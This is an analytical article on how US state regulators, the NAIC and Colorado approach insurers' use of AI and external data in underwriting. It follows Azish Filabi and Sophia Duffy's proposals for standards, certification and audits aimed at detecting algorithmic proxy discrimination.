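# Azish Filabi on regulating insurers' use of AI: the NAIC and the states

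## State insurance law and the gaps Filabi saw in 2021

Azish Filabi is a lawyer and business ethicist who has argued since 2021 that American insurance law is poorly equipped to catch discrimination by algorithms. Her main concern is underwriting, where an insurer decides whether to cover an applicant, which risk class to assign and what price to charge. She developed the argument with Sophia Duffy, a lawyer and accountant. They want underwriting algorithms to meet common standards, be certified before use and be independently audited afterwards. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which state regulators draft common standards, adopted principles for AI in 2020 and a model bulletin in 2023. Colorado passed its own law on insurers' data and algorithms in 2021.

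Filabi is managing director of the Cary M. Maguire Center for Ethics in Financial Services, according to The American College of Financial Services' *Building AI Literacy for Proactive Risk Management* (August 2026). She has a law degree from the University of Virginia (Kiplinger, *Azish Filabi, JD*) and once worked as a bank regulatory lawyer at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York (World Economic Forum, *Azish Filabi*). The Center, which is part of the College, has studied AI since 2020. It started with underwriting because, as Filabi told Susan Rupe in *AI and ethics* (2025), "we wanted to make sure that processes are fair, unbiased and inclusive."

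### When discrimination is lawful

The federal McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945 leaves the oversight of insurers in the United States largely to state insurance departments. Federal law usually overrides conflicting state law, but under the Act a state's insurance law prevails unless the federal law deals specifically with insurance. Lawyers call this reverse preemption.

In *AI, Ethics and Life Insurance*, a white paper the Center published in March 2021, Filabi and Duffy explain that federal law offers little recourse to an applicant who suspects discrimination. Courts have not applied the Civil Rights Act of 1964 to life insurance underwriting. The Federal Insurance Office, created in 2010, monitors the market but does not regulate insurers.

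The NAIC does not fill that gap, because it is an association of regulators with no regulatory power of its own. According to the *Statement from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners on AI Executive Order* (2025), it represents the chief insurance regulators of all 50 states, the District of Columbia and the US territories. These regulators can agree on a model law or bulletin through the NAIC, but it binds insurers only in the states that adopt it.

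State law lets insurers discriminate, within limits, because they set prices by telling applicants apart by risk. Filabi and Duffy give the usual two reasons for allowing this: a person who is less likely to die soon gets a lower price, and a person with risky habits has a reason to change them. The law forbids *unfair* discrimination, a term with a narrow, technical meaning in most states. A rate is "unfairly discriminatory" if it rests on a factor that has no connection to risk, or only a remote one. Under that standard, any factor that corresponds to a difference in risk is acceptable, whichever group it burdens. Some states go further and restrict or ban particular characteristics, such as race or national origin, whatever their statistical value.

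### A model with no race data

Life insurers no longer use race in underwriting. Filabi and Duffy mainly worry that an algorithm can bring it back without anyone intending to, and they illustrate this with an imaginary underwriting program that uses credit information and criminal history.

Neither input refers to race. But past discrimination left Black and Hispanic Americans with less access to credit and lower credit scores, and the criminal justice system has punished them disproportionately. An applicant with a poor score and a criminal record is therefore more likely than average to be Black or Hispanic. If the program also links this profile to higher costs, the insurer declines these applicants or charges them more. That makes financial sense for the insurer, but it leaves Black and Hispanic Americans as groups with less coverage or makes them pay more for it. The example is hypothetical,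 and the paper does not measure the effect in any real insurer's model.

This example is not clearly *proxy discrimination*. Under the definition Filabi and Duffy take from the legal scholars Anya Prince and Daniel Schwarcz, a neutral-looking practice must disproportionately harm a protected group and be useful to the discriminator at least partly because of that disparity. The example clearly meets the first condition, which on its own is disparate impact, a worse outcome for a protected group whatever the intent. The second condition depends on why credit scores predict early death. If money trouble shortens lives in much the same way for everyone, the score reflects a real risk and the harm to one group is a side effect. If the score is useful mainly because it sorts people by race, and race is tied to mortality for other reasons, using it is proxy discrimination. The white paper moves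 between disparate impact and proxy discrimination without specifying which one the law should forbid.

The general test in state law is whether the factor relates to risk, which a good proxy does. The test addresses neither question. Filabi and Duffy write that incarceration data may be accurate and even highly correlated with life expectancy and still yield biased results, because of the social conditions that produced the data. Making the model more accurate would not help with that bias.

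Insurers also cannot easily check their own results. Life insurers stopped collecting data on applicants' race, so they have no direct way to compare outcomes between racial groups. Filabi and Duffy contrast this with lending, where they say federal rules require lenders to collect race-related data, which regulators use to look for disparities. Checking is harder still because many insurers buy their underwriting software from companies that will not disclose how it works.

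In the paper, "AI-enabled underwriting" covers algorithms that generate data about applicants as well as those that assess them. Filabi and Duffy acknowledge in a note that systems fully mimicking human decisions were not in use. They see a potential benefit in the technology, because faster and cheaper underwriting could bring in people whom insurers have served badly. They cite a survey by the insurance agency Haven Life in which the median Black respondent had $50,000 of life cover and the median white respondent had $150,000, although the two groups' median incomes differed by only about $5,000.

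### The NAIC's principles of August 2020

When Filabi and Duffy wrote, the closest thing to a national position on all this was seven months old. In August 2020 the NAIC unanimously adopted five principles for AI in insurance. As PropertyCasualty360's *NAIC officially adopts artificial intelligence principles* (2020) summarised them, AI should be:

- fair and ethical, which includes respect for the rule of law;
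- accountable, with responsibility for the creation, implementation and impacts of a system;
- compliant, with the knowledge and resources to follow insurance law;
- transparent, with proper disclosures and a way to inquire about and review AI-driven decisions;
- secure, safe and robust.

The NAIC's working group on AI took its principles from those of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which 42 countries, including the United States, had adopted. The NAIC principles had no legal force. Business Record reported that Jon Godfread, the North Dakota commissioner who chaired the working group, called them "aspirational guideposts." In a comment letter that the NAIC published, one commenter on the draft welcomed the decision to make them guidance only, with no legal liability attached. The commenter also noted that regulators and interested parties had argued longest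 about discrimination, particularly proxy discrimination. *Uncertainty reigns for US insurers as industry adopts AI standards*, a news report in The Star, called the result "largely broad-brush notions" for a technology just coming into use.

Filabi and Duffy read the principles more generously. They see trust at the centre of the framework and quote the phrase "implementing trustworthy solutions," which comes from a summary of the principles and does not appear in the adopted text. They put more weight on accountability. Being accountable for a system's *impacts* demands more of an insurer than obeying the statutes that apply to it, because it covers consequences that no statute mentions, and Filabi and Duffy conclude that the NAIC had set "a high bar for social responsibility." The Star quoted wording from the NAIC task force that supports them, under which insurers should answer for the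 impacts of an AI system "even if the impacts are unintended." That would cover the applicant with the poor credit score. But the bar was an ethical one, since no insurer could lose its licence for falling short of a guidepost.

Trust also depends on whether an insurer can explain its decisions. Consumers who are turned down are entitled to know why and to dispute the decision. Filabi and Duffy expected decisions to become harder to explain as models drew on correlations that a human analyst could not readily see, and harder still when a vendor kept its algorithm secret. They wanted insurers to share responsibility for understanding the systems they buy and asked regulators to specify who is legally responsible for what.

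### Fifty sets of rules

For the binding rules one had to go to the states, and Filabi and Duffy found them badly uneven. Their paper gives the share of states and territories that prohibit, restrict or expressly permit each of nine factors in life insurance underwriting. These are seven of them:

| Factor | What states and territories did, per Filabi and Duffy |
|---|---|
| Race | 24% prohibit |
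| National origin | 24% prohibit |
| Religion | 20% prohibit |
| Gender | 2% prohibit, 98% expressly permit |
| Age | 24% generally restrict, 76% expressly permit |
| Credit score | about 75% generally restrict, about 25% expressly permit, under 10% have a specific limit or ban |
| Zip code | 2% prohibit, 16% limit in some way, 78% generally restrict |

These figures are rough. Some rows in the paper add up to more than 100%, and the underlying legal analysis comes mainly from law review articles of 2014 and 2020. The figure for race counts only specific bans. The industry had given up pricing by race, but in the other 76% of jurisdictions, which had no specific ban, applicants had to rely on the general test and on the industry's own restraint.

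For algorithms, the rows on credit scores and zip codes matter more, because these inputs are the most likely to stand in for race. In the paper, to "generally restrict" a factor means only to require that it correspond to risk. So in about three-quarters of jurisdictions an insurer could use a credit score as long as it predicted risk, and in most of the others the law expressly allowed it. Filabi and Duffy's own complaint is that how well the law protects applicants depends on where they live, and that automation could spread the effects of those differences faster and further.

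### New York and California

According to the white paper, only two states had issued mandates directly relevant to big data and AI in underwriting, and only New York had addressed the subject squarely. In June 2017 its Department of Financial Services wrote to every life insurer authorised in the state. It asked what outside data they used, who supplied it and how their algorithms weighted it, according to Sullivan & Cromwell's *New York Department of Financial Services Addresses Use of External Consumer Data* (2019). Some of the data insurers reported was ordinary, such as home ownership and credit information, but Mayer Brown's *An Unconventional Circular Letter* (2019) also mentions models said to predict a person's health from shopping history, social media use or appearance in photographs.

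The department responded with a circular letter in January 2019. Before using an outside data source, an insurer must determine for itself, rather than rely on a vendor's assurance, that the source does not draw on prohibited criteria such as race. The insurer must also be able to show that its use of the data is not unfairly discriminatory. To do so, it needs actuarial support or experience and a valid explanation of why the data should distinguish one applicant from another. This requirement is stricter than the general test in most states because a correlation alone is not enough. If an applicant gets an unfavorable result, the insurer must disclose the specific reasons and the source of the information behind them.

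Filabi and Duffy thought this too weak. New York had left insurers to evaluate their own data and systems, which in their view "implies that internal review is sufficient." That is a little unfair, because the department reserved the right to audit insurers' algorithms and models, and to fine insurers or revoke their licences, as Sullivan & Cromwell note. Mayer Brown even expected some companies to find the letter "too explicit and challenging to satisfy." Filabi and Duffy's second objection is stronger. They said the rules required insurers to evaluate themselves but didn't explain how. As both law firms describe it, the letter lists questions but prescribes no statistical test, so the department's examiners would have had no agreed method either.

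According to Sullivan & Cromwell, the letter's definition of external data also leaves out criminal history searches, a gap the white paper does not mention. One of the two inputs in Filabi and Duffy's example therefore fell at least partly outside the strictest rule in the country, although New York's ordinary ban on racial discrimination still applied to it.

California approached the matter through disclosure. Under Proposition 103, which voters passed in 1988, most property and casualty insurers must get the state's approval before they change their rates, and members of the public have 45 days to ask for a hearing. Some insurers had marked the underwriting rules in their applications "confidential" or "trade secret." The California Department of Insurance rejected that practice in August 2018 in *Confidentiality of Underwriting Rules Filed with Rate Applications*. The department's lawyers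 reasoned that the public cannot judge a rate without seeing the rules behind it, so the rules must be open to inspection however the insurer labels them.

Filabi and Duffy say that this "essentially mandated algorithm transparency" for property and casualty insurance. The opinion never mentions algorithms, but it defines an underwriting rule as any rule or factor that an insurer uses to accept, reject or classify risks, which can reasonably be read to include a scoring model. In *California Public Disclosure Rule May Mean Trouble for Insurtech* (2018), the law firm Akin Gump warned start-ups with proprietary underwriting technology of the same implication, though it added that the courts might ultimately decide the matter. The opinion is also weaker than a regulation, because the statute that governs such letters, reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Insurance Code*, bars anyone from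 treating them as a rule or a standard of general application. Nor did it cover life insurance, the subject of the white paper. Even within property and casualty, Filabi and Duffy point out, California had given no guidance on where discrimination might come from or how to review, audit or certify a system.

The last gap Filabi and Duffy identified existed in every state. An insurer could defend a factor by showing a statistical relationship to risk, but no standard specified how strong that relationship had to be. A factor that only slightly improved mortality predictions could pass as easily as one that greatly improved them, even if the slight improvement came with serious harm to one racial group. A machine-learning system can search through thousands of factors and will find many weak correlations, so the lack of a standard matters more than it might with a dozen familiar factors. Filabi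 and Duffy wanted industry and regulators to settle how much a factor must contribute, along with the standards for certification and audits, before AI-enabled underwriting became widespread.

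## The 2022 proposal to legislators: standards, certification and audits

A year after the white paper, Filabi and Duffy took their proposal to the National Council of Insurance Legislators (NCOIL), a body of state legislators that drafts model insurance laws. NCOIL's special committee on race in underwriting had finished its work in 2021, leaving a resolution that NCOIL should review insurers' use of AI to make sure it was not unfairly discriminatory. Filabi and Duffy opened that review on 5 March 2022, when they spoke at a committee meeting in Las Vegas. According to NCOIL's *Draft Minutes* (2022), Duffy mostly explained how an algorithm can infer race and why existing rules miss it, while Filabi covered accountability and most of the proposed remedy.

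Some states rule on each underwriting factor individually. Duffy doubted that regulators could keep up, since insurers now had thousands of factors available and the number grew every day. Other states or proposals ban unfair discrimination in general. Duffy said such a ban works when an insurer uses race directly, but cannot uncover a system that infers race from credit scores, criminal history and social media. The insurer may not notice the inference either. She and Filabi therefore wanted some form of testing. They had studied only life insurance, though Duffy thought the principles would apply to many other lines of insurance.

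### The chain from aggregator to insurer

Insurers have used credit scores and criminal records for years, but Filabi told the committee that companies now gather such data in one place, where an algorithm can correlate it with social media and medical records. She described a chain of companies that ends with the insurer. Data aggregators collect the data people generate when they shop or search the internet, and look for patterns of behaviour in it. Algorithm developers build the tools that assess applicants. Some insurers do this in house, but many buy from vendors.

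Suppose an insurance applicant doesn't smoke but regularly buys cigarettes for her father. An aggregator has card records showing the purchases, a developer's model treats them as a sign of smoking, and the insurer charges her a smoker's premium. If she asks why, the insurer may know only that the system classed her as a smoker.

Financial regulators have limited authority over anyone in this chain except the insurer. Filabi argued that punishing the insurer may not solve the problem, because it often cannot see the data or the assumptions inside a proprietary algorithm. The aggregators and developers can see them, and she thought they were "probably best positioned to address any problems or issues." She had no ready way for regulators to reach them. When Senator Robert Mills of Louisiana asked whether there were three big aggregators or 300, she said it was "probably somewhere in the middle."

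The white paper had suggested reaching vendors through the insurers that hire them. Filabi and Duffy proposed model contract clauses between insurer and vendor, with outside audits to check that both sides kept to them. They cited a precedent in investment advice, the Securities and Exchange Commission's 2017 recommendation that firms using automated "robo-advisors" adopt written policies for testing their algorithms and overseeing any third party that develops or owns the code.

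One federal law does apply directly to some vendors, as a lawsuit over life insurance data, *Healy v. Milliman, Inc.*, has since shown. The facts below come from the appeals court's opinion by Thomas (2026). Milliman, a Seattle firm, collects applicants' medical and prescription histories from pharmacies, health insurers and similar sources, and sells reports on them to life insurers. It matches about 87% of the information by social security number. It matches the rest by name, date of birth, zip code and gender, and sometimes accepts near matches, even when the record carries a different social security number. Milliman then applies the insurer's own criteria and flags each item red, yellow or green. A red flag means the insurer should decline the applicant without further review.

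James Healy applied to Americo for life insurance in April 2020. Milliman's report on him contained another person's records, with red flags for conditions including liver disease and diabetes. Healy was healthy, but Americo turned him down. He sued Milliman under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which requires companies that sell consumer reports to adopt reasonable procedures to ensure maximum possible accuracy. His side identified 311,226 reports that combined a mismatched Social Security number with at least one yellow or red flag. A district court dismissed the class claim over those reports because Healy had no direct evidence that other class members had been harmed. In January 2026 the appeals court reversed, holding that circumstantial evidence could be enough, and sent the question back to the district court. It did not decide whether Milliman had broken the law. Milliman has since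 agreed to pay $15.5 million under a proposed settlement, which the plaintiffs submitted for preliminary court approval, according to Law360's *Milliman Reaches $15.5M Deal In Life Insurance FCRA Suit*.

The case narrows Filabi's complaint but does not refute it. Her complaint was about what financial regulators can do, and here a private citizen had to sue, in a case that took six years to reach a proposed settlement. But the white paper had also included the accuracy of big data in the gap in vendors' liability, and that part of the gap is evidently not total. The case does not help with discrimination. If Milliman's records had been correct and its red flags had still fallen mostly on Black applicants, a rule about accurate reports would have given them no claim. The case also complicates the picture of a chain, since Milliman both gathered the data and scored it, using criteria the insurer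 supplied.

### Mistakes rather than bias

Filabi told the legislators that algorithm bias was "actually not a great construct" for dealing with the problems of algorithms in insurance. She preferred to talk about mistakes and risk management. NCOIL's minutes contain little of her reasoning, but her examples suggest she thought that calling an algorithm biased does not identify what went wrong, because insurers lawfully treat people differently every day. She seems to have favored talking about mistakes because a mistake happens at a particular point, and one can ask who made it. In discussing her examples of mistakes, she repeatedly returned to transparency and accountability.

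Filabi sorted the risks into three types. One is the category mistake, which occurs when data are mislabelled. She gave the example of facial recognition software that marks a non-smoker as a smoker. The same kind of mistake occurs when an applicant who buys cigarettes for her father is classed as a smoker.

Process mistakes are faults in an algorithm's design. The developer may include data that is irrelevant to mortality. Filabi wondered, for example, whether membership of a Facebook group for African American breast cancer survivors was relevant. The developer may also unintentionally include data that the law forbids, such as national origin in some states. In the smoking example, giving a card purchase the same weight as a medical test would be a process mistake.

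The remaining category, social implications, covers decisions that are legal and based on accurate information but raise questions about who benefits from insurance. Suppose the model is well designed, uses correct data and correctly identifies nearly all smokers, but those smokers come disproportionately from one poor community. Higher prices would then leave that community with less cover.

The vocabulary works well for Healy's case and for the cigarette buyer, where someone can find the error and correct it, but badly for the example Filabi and Duffy used in 2021, in which nobody made a mistake and accurate credit and criminal records still put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage. Filabi called social implications "a much bigger category" and said the framework would attempt to address it. Whether it can do so depends almost entirely on the standard it sets for outcomes.

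### What the standards would cover

Filabi said that certification and audits should be based on the standards. She wanted the standards to cover the whole industry, because she found it hard to imagine only a handful of companies raising their practices. At that point, the standards were questions regulators could ask insurers about accuracy, actuarial significance and outcomes.

On accuracy, regulators would ask how reliable data must be before an algorithm may use them. Card records show what a person bought, but Filabi asked how one would determine whether the buyer also consumed it. Card records can also err against the insurer, since a smoker who pays cash for cigarettes won't appear in them as a smoker and may get a non-smoker's price. The white paper had also raised the question of whether institutional bias has shaped the data.

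Actuarial significance is how much an input contributes to assessing risk. Filabi proposed a sliding scale for it. The link between smoking and mortality is well established, so information about smoking itself could carry more weight. A card purchase supports only an inference about smoking, and she asked how close such data should have to be to the actual behaviour.

Filabi said that she and Duffy had just published their approach in the NAIC's *Journal of Insurance Regulation*. *AI-Enabled Underwriting Brings New Challenges for Life Insurance* (2021), a summary of the research by their employer, The American College of Financial Services, states the rule more definitely, though it is dated a year before her remarks. Under this rule, insurers may use an input that has a causal link to the risk, and any other input only if it meets an agreed threshold of actuarial significance and accuracy.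 A medical test for smoking would pass easily. A card record of cigarette purchases would presumably have to meet the threshold, because buying cigarettes does not itself shorten anyone's life. The summary gives no figure for the threshold, which leaves open the question Filabi and Duffy had raised in 2021 of how strongly a factor must predict risk, but the proposal does give someone the job of answering it.

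If money trouble shortens lives, an insurer could argue that a poor credit score has a causal link to mortality. The causal rule would then permit the score without requiring it to meet any threshold, however heavily it burdened Black applicants, and only the standard for outcomes could catch the problem.

Filabi called that standard "a tough one that everyone's struggling with." She asked what a financially inclusive market would look like, and whether current rates of offers and acceptances were a good enough starting point. The American College of Financial Services says a target could be based on the firm's intended clientele, insurance rates before the firm used AI, or a more inclusive level that the parties agree on.

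These would produce very different results. Under a target based on rates before AI, existing gaps would count as acceptable, including the gap in cover between Black and white policyholders that the white paper had cited. A target based on intended clientele could be even easier to meet, because an insurer that marketed only to wealthy customers could match it even if poorer people never applied. The white paper had warned that AI-driven marketing might exclude lower-income communities by selecting people according to education or expected value as customers. Only the agreed target would require any improvement, but it is also the one most likely to cause disagreement among the people who have to set it.

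Filabi answered that the industry and regulators would have to settle the matter together. In 2021 she and Duffy had also wanted consumer and community groups involved. She did not mention these groups in her remarks on outcomes, and the College did not include them in its account of who would write the standards, although they represent the people with the most to gain from an ambitious target.

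### Certification before use, audit afterwards

An algorithm's designer would certify that it met the standards before an insurer used it. Filabi was content to let vendors, and insurers that built their own systems, certify themselves at this stage. The certificate would also cover how the company selects, controls and tests its models. For the smoking model, the developer would have to vouch for the accuracy of the card data and justify the weight it gave them.

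Certification partly addresses the problem of the chain, because the company that understands the algorithm has to vouch for it. But certification matters only if there are consequences for certifying falsely. Filabi did not tell the committee what would happen to a vendor that certified a bad model, and she wanted a new framework because regulators had limited authority over vendors.

An independent third party would carry out the audit later. Filabi said an outside firm would have the skills and independence for the work and could compare data from across the industry. In 2021, Filabi and Duffy had also allowed for internal audits, which are cheaper, but noted the conflict of interest when a company has to find and report its own discrimination.

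Filabi said an audit could work even if the vendor kept its algorithm secret, because the auditor could examine the outputs. To check the smoking model, an auditor would need a list of applicants, the class the system gave each one, and separate evidence of who smokes. The auditor could then count how often the system labels a non-smoker as a smoker and compare error rates across groups. The white paper mentions "fairness tests" of this kind.

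However, auditors could not explain a bad result from the outputs alone. They might find that the system wrongly labels more Hispanic than white applicants as smokers, but not whether the card data or the weights caused the error. The developer would still have to examine the model's inner workings to fix it. Filabi also described the audit as a check on whether the algorithm had worked as originally intended, but a model can do that and still harm one group. The College's version is stronger on this point because its auditors would compare the outputs with the agreed standards, which include targets for outcomes.

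What an auditor could conclude also depends on the definition of proxy discrimination. The American College of Financial Services uses the term whenever a neutral factor disproportionately affects a protected class. This is disparate impact, which an auditor could show with figures on outcomes alone. Under the white paper's narrower definition, which depends on why a factor is useful to the insurer, an auditor would also have to know why cigarette purchases predict early death, and could not learn that from a table of decisions. Duffy asked the committee, "How do we even define unfair discrimination so that we can test for it?" She did not answer the question, but spoke of tests that would raise flags for insurers to investigate, a more modest aim than proving discrimination.

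### Who would run it

Representative Jim Dunnigan of Utah, who chaired the meeting, asked whether anyone could do the certifying and who the auditors would be. Duffy replied that insurers or developers could essentially certify in house. For the audits, she wanted an organisation "somewhere in the middle," neither a regulatory agency nor a wholly industry-facing company. She suggested something like a data aggregator with access to information from many insurers.

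She did not name an existing organisation that fitted the description. Her answer is also in tension with Filabi's account of the chain, in which data aggregators are among the companies that regulators struggle to reach. An aggregator that depended on insurers for its data, and perhaps for its income, would need strong protection to count as independent.

The auditor would also need to know applicants' race, or something close to it, and life insurers no longer collect that information. The white paper proposed that a third party hold the data "or its equivalent" and analyse the impact of insurers' decisions. That would keep race data away from underwriters and protect insurers from accusations of misusing it. This division is sensible, but the paper does not explain where the data would come from. If the third party asked applicants, some would refuse. If it estimated race from other information,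 it would be deliberately making the kind of inference that Duffy feared an underwriting system would make by accident, and any errors would carry over into the audit.

The American College of Financial Services gives the fullest plan for governing insurers' use of AI. The NAIC would develop standards in partnership with industry, legal mandates would require companies to adopt them, and an independent self-regulatory body would oversee certification and audits. The earlier white paper was less specific. It recommended that regulators work on the standards with industry organisations and outside experts in ethical software development, and that an independent organisation audit each firm. It did not assign the drafting to the NAIC or mention a self-regulatory body.

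Since the NAIC cannot issue such mandates, state legislators or regulators would have to adopt the standards one state at a time, and applicants in a state that refused would still be protected only by the old rules. The plan would make protection similar across states only if nearly all of them adopted the standards, so Filabi and Duffy had good reason to seek out legislators. Filabi warned the legislators against rules so strict or quantitative that consumers lost the benefits of the technology, and she called the research the beginning of a conversation.

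It is harder to judge whether the industry can be trusted to police itself. The College says that the framework would "empower the insurance industry to self-regulate," but the white paper had warned that managers or developers excited by the promised efficiencies might cut corners to reach their goals. Filabi later co-authored a paper, much more sceptical of private companies, on AI systems that can stay helpful and harmless as society's understanding of those terms changes. According to the American College of Financial Services' summary, *Adaptable Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the paper argues that market pressures have left private industry "fundamentally incapable" of developing AI that the public can trust, and calls for public investment and a publicly governed research programme.

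That paper is about AI development in general, not insurance, so it does not withdraw the 2022 proposal. In her interview with Rupe the following month, Filabi described the framework's audits, testing and certification with no sign of regret. The two positions are also closer than they look, since the framework included mandates and outside audits and never relied on insurers' goodwill alone. Still, a vendor that certifies its own product is under commercial pressure to approve it, and the self-regulatory body would have to resist that pressure. The College calls the body independent but does not specify in its summary who would pay for it or appoint its members.

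## Colorado's testing rules and how prescriptive Filabi wants regulation to be

When Filabi and Duffy spoke to NCOIL in March 2022, Colorado already had a law that called for insurers to test for discrimination, but nobody had settled what the test would be. The governor had signed Senate Bill 21-169 on 6 July 2021, after the state Senate passed the final version by 19 votes to 13, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Restrict Insurers' Use Of External Consumer Data* (2021). Colorado still had no test in force in June 2026.

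### What the act forbids

Under the Colorado Revised Statutes' *Insurers' use of external consumer data and information sources* (2021), an insurer may not unfairly discriminate by race, national or ethnic origin, religion, sex, disability or several other traits, in anything from marketing to claims. It also may not use external consumer data, directly or through an algorithm or predictive model, in a way that unfairly discriminates by these traits. This data is outside information that supplements traditional underwriting or indicates a person's lifestyle, such as credit scores, purchasing habits, social media habits and court records. It would include the card records in Filabi's smoking example.

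Most states require only that a factor be related to risk. Colorado also limits how much harm that relationship can justify. Under its act, using external data is unfair if the data correlate with a protected characteristic, the group does disproportionately badly as a result, and the bad outcome "exceeds the reasonable correlation to the underlying insurance practice," including losses and underwriting costs. Suppose, with invented figures, that a credit score leads an insurer to charge Black applicants 20% more on average, when the extra deaths it predicts would justify only 12% more. Most states would allow the score because it predicts deaths, but on the most natural reading of Colorado's act, using it would be unfair because the increase is larger than the predicted deaths justify.

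This is a disparate impact rule with a defence for the insurer. Unlike the white paper's definition of proxy discrimination, it can be applied without knowing *why* a factor is useful. The act also partly addresses Filabi and Duffy's complaint from that same year that there was no standard for how strongly a factor must predict risk, though it does not define "reasonable."

The legislature left that, and nearly everything else, to the insurance commissioner, who must consult insurers, agents and consumer representatives and then write rules for each type of insurance. Two of the required provisions are close to the certification Filabi and Duffy proposed. An officer of the insurer must attest that the company has a working system for detecting discrimination, and insurers must be allowed to use data and models that the state's Division of Insurance has already assessed and cleared. Under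 Filabi and Duffy's proposal, the algorithm's developer would vouch for it.

The act has some large exceptions. Insurers do not have to test traditional underwriting practices unless they are part of a model that also uses external data. Their submissions to the division are confidential, and an applicant cannot obtain them under open records law or use them in a private lawsuit. California took the opposite view of underwriting rules in 2018.

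### The governance rules

Commissioner Michael Conway began with life insurance underwriting at a public meeting on 17 February 2022, described in Carlton Fields' *Colorado Division of Insurance "Conducts" Its First Stakeholder Meeting*. The division adopted its first regulation in September 2023, effective 14 November. The regulation covers how life insurers manage external data and models. Alston & Bird's *New Final AI Regulation from Colorado Department of Insurance* (2023) lists 13 required components, including board oversight, an inventory of every model and its versions, monitoring for models that become less accurate over time, a documented process for choosing vendors, and a description of the insurer's testing for discrimination. An insurer that finds unfair discrimination must remedy it.

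The regulation deals only with race, although the act protects many other traits. In *Protecting consumers* (2024), Milliman, the firm that James Healy sued, explains that statisticians can estimate race from commonly available data. Milliman also says that the insurer remains responsible for what it buys, but a vendor may send its documentation straight to the division. This provision bears on Filabi's chain of companies, because a vendor that refuses to show its algorithm to a customer may still show it to the regulator.

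In 2025 the division extended these duties to private car insurers and health plans. It also added two requirements, which Alvarez, Baysinger and colleagues (2025) describe in *Colorado Division of Insurance Adopts Amended AI Governance Regulation*. Insurers must make sure external data are credible, relevant and appropriate for their purpose, and health plans must make a medical provider ultimately responsible when an algorithm informs a decision to deny or modify a request to authorise care. The amended regulation took effect on 15 October 2025, and the car insurers and health plans must comply fully by July 2026.

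### How the draft test would have worked

The governance rules required insurers to document their testing but did not specify how to test. The Colorado Division of Insurance addressed that in a separate draft, *Concerning Quantitative Testing of External Consumer Data and Information Sources*, which it released for comment in late September 2023. The draft applied only to life insurers.

An insurer would first estimate the race of everyone who had applied since it began using external data. The draft prescribed a method called Bayesian Improved First Name Surname Geocoding, which combines a person's names and location with census data and lists of names to give a probability for each of four groups: Hispanic, Black, Asian or Pacific Islander, and White. This would give an auditor race data when insurers hold none, though with some error. Milliman calls the method "fairly accurate, but certainly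 not perfect," and notes that the draft left unclear whether to use the probabilities or each person's most likely group.

Next, the insurer would run a logistic regression, a standard method for modelling yes-or-no outcomes, to see whether approval rates differed by race. It could control for policy type, amount of cover, age, gender and tobacco use. The insurer could stop if the difference in approval rates from White applicants was not statistically significant (a p-value of .05 or more) or was smaller than five percentage points. Otherwise, it would have to look for the variables responsible.

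In an example with invented figures, an insurer used external data on 20,000 applicants, of whom 14,000 were White, 2,500 Hispanic, 2,000 Black and 1,500 Asian or Pacific Islander.

| Estimated group | Approved | Gap with White applicants after controls | p-value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 88% | | | Comparison group |
| Black | 80% | 6 points | below .001 | Test the variables |
| Hispanic | 84% | 3 points | below .001 | Stop |
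| Asian or Pacific Islander | 87% | 1 point | about .3 | Stop |

The raw gap for Black applicants is eight points. Differences in age and the other control variables account for two of those points, and the remaining six are enough to trigger further testing. The gap for Hispanic applicants is almost certainly not due to chance, but the insurer does not have to act on it.

The result also depends on the number of applicants. With only 1,000 applicants in the same proportions, the same six-point gap would have a p-value of about .15, and the insurer could stop testing. The threshold is also set in percentage points, so an insurer that refused 2% of White applicants and 6% of Black applicants would pass, although Black applicants were three times as likely to be turned down.

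The draft had a parallel test for prices. An insurer had to test its variables if a group paid significantly more per $1,000 of cover than White policyholders and at least 5% more than the average for all policies. If the average were $2.00, the 5% threshold would be $2.10.

To test the variables, the insurer would run two regressions with all its external data and traditional factors, adding estimated race only to the second. It would then compare each external variable's weight in the two. If, for example, the credit score's weight fell from 0.40 to 0.31 when estimated race was added, the change would be a sign under the draft that the score was partly standing in for race. The insurer would then have to take steps to remedy the outcome and test again.

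At this stage of the test, the draft treated a variable as unfairly discriminatory if its weight changed at all. Two regressions on real data almost never give identical weights, so nearly every external variable would fail. The regressions also predicted approvals and prices, when testing whether a credit score is useful because it tracks race requires predicting deaths. The output of a program with no access to race depends only on its other inputs, so if a regression captured those inputs perfectly, adding race would explain nothing more, however large the gap between groups. The weights would change mainly because the regression was an imperfect copy of the insurer's system. Because the draft didn't predict deaths, it also never measured whether an outcome exceeded its "reasonable correlation" to risk, which is what the act forbids.

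The draft would have treated the factors in Filabi and Duffy's 2021 example differently. The credit score is external data, but the draft classed adult felony convictions as a traditional factor where they relate directly to mortality. Such convictions could help push an insurer over the five-point threshold, but the insurer would not have to remedy their effect.

### The insurers' objection

The American Council of Life Insurers (ACLI), the industry's trade association, had objected to the governance draft of February 2023, before the testing draft existed. *Colorado rule bars AI, data discrimination in life insurance* (Morelli, 2023) reports that the ACLI's senior actuary, Brian Bayerle, called Colorado's approach "extremely prescriptive" and said the level of detail "appears unworkable." Bayerle expected the approach to discourage innovation and doubted that the information collected would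 be much use.

Jason Lapham, who ran the division's policy on big data and AI, made the case for rules in Government Technology's *Colorado Aims to Prevent AI-Driven Discrimination in Insurance*. The division had surveyed ten insurers and found that some had "fairly little to no governance" over external data and AI tools, while others were well advanced. Lapham accepted that insurers may price for risk but wanted to be sure similar customers were not paying different prices. Two consumer groups, the Consumer Federation of America and the Center for Economic Justice, went further and wanted the life insurance framework applied to car insurance with virtually no changes, Milliman reports.

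The survey is a good argument for having some rule, but it is much weaker evidence that insurers needed 13 components or a particular regression. The critics had a stronger case on the testing draft. The American Academy of Actuaries (2023) told Conway that it supported the aim of preventing unfair discrimination but thought the procedure too prescriptive, and it asked for flexibility as practices and technology changed. Other commenters worried that naming one method of estimating race would shut out better ones.

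Still, if every insurer runs the same regression, the regulator can compare the results, and no insurer can choose the test that makes it look best.

The ACLI did not reject testing outright, and in June 2024 it presented its own draft regulation. The division met with the ACLI that September, according to the American Academy of Actuaries (2024), but no regulation followed. In October 2024 the division told life insurers that their annual reports need not describe any testing yet. A year later, in *Revised Bulletin No. B-10.004* (2025), it renewed the waiver for 2025 and said it would expect the description in later reports. It then dropped that deadline too. The bulletin's version of 10 June 2026 covers life, car and health insurers and lasts until the division adopts a testing regulation, according to ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004*.

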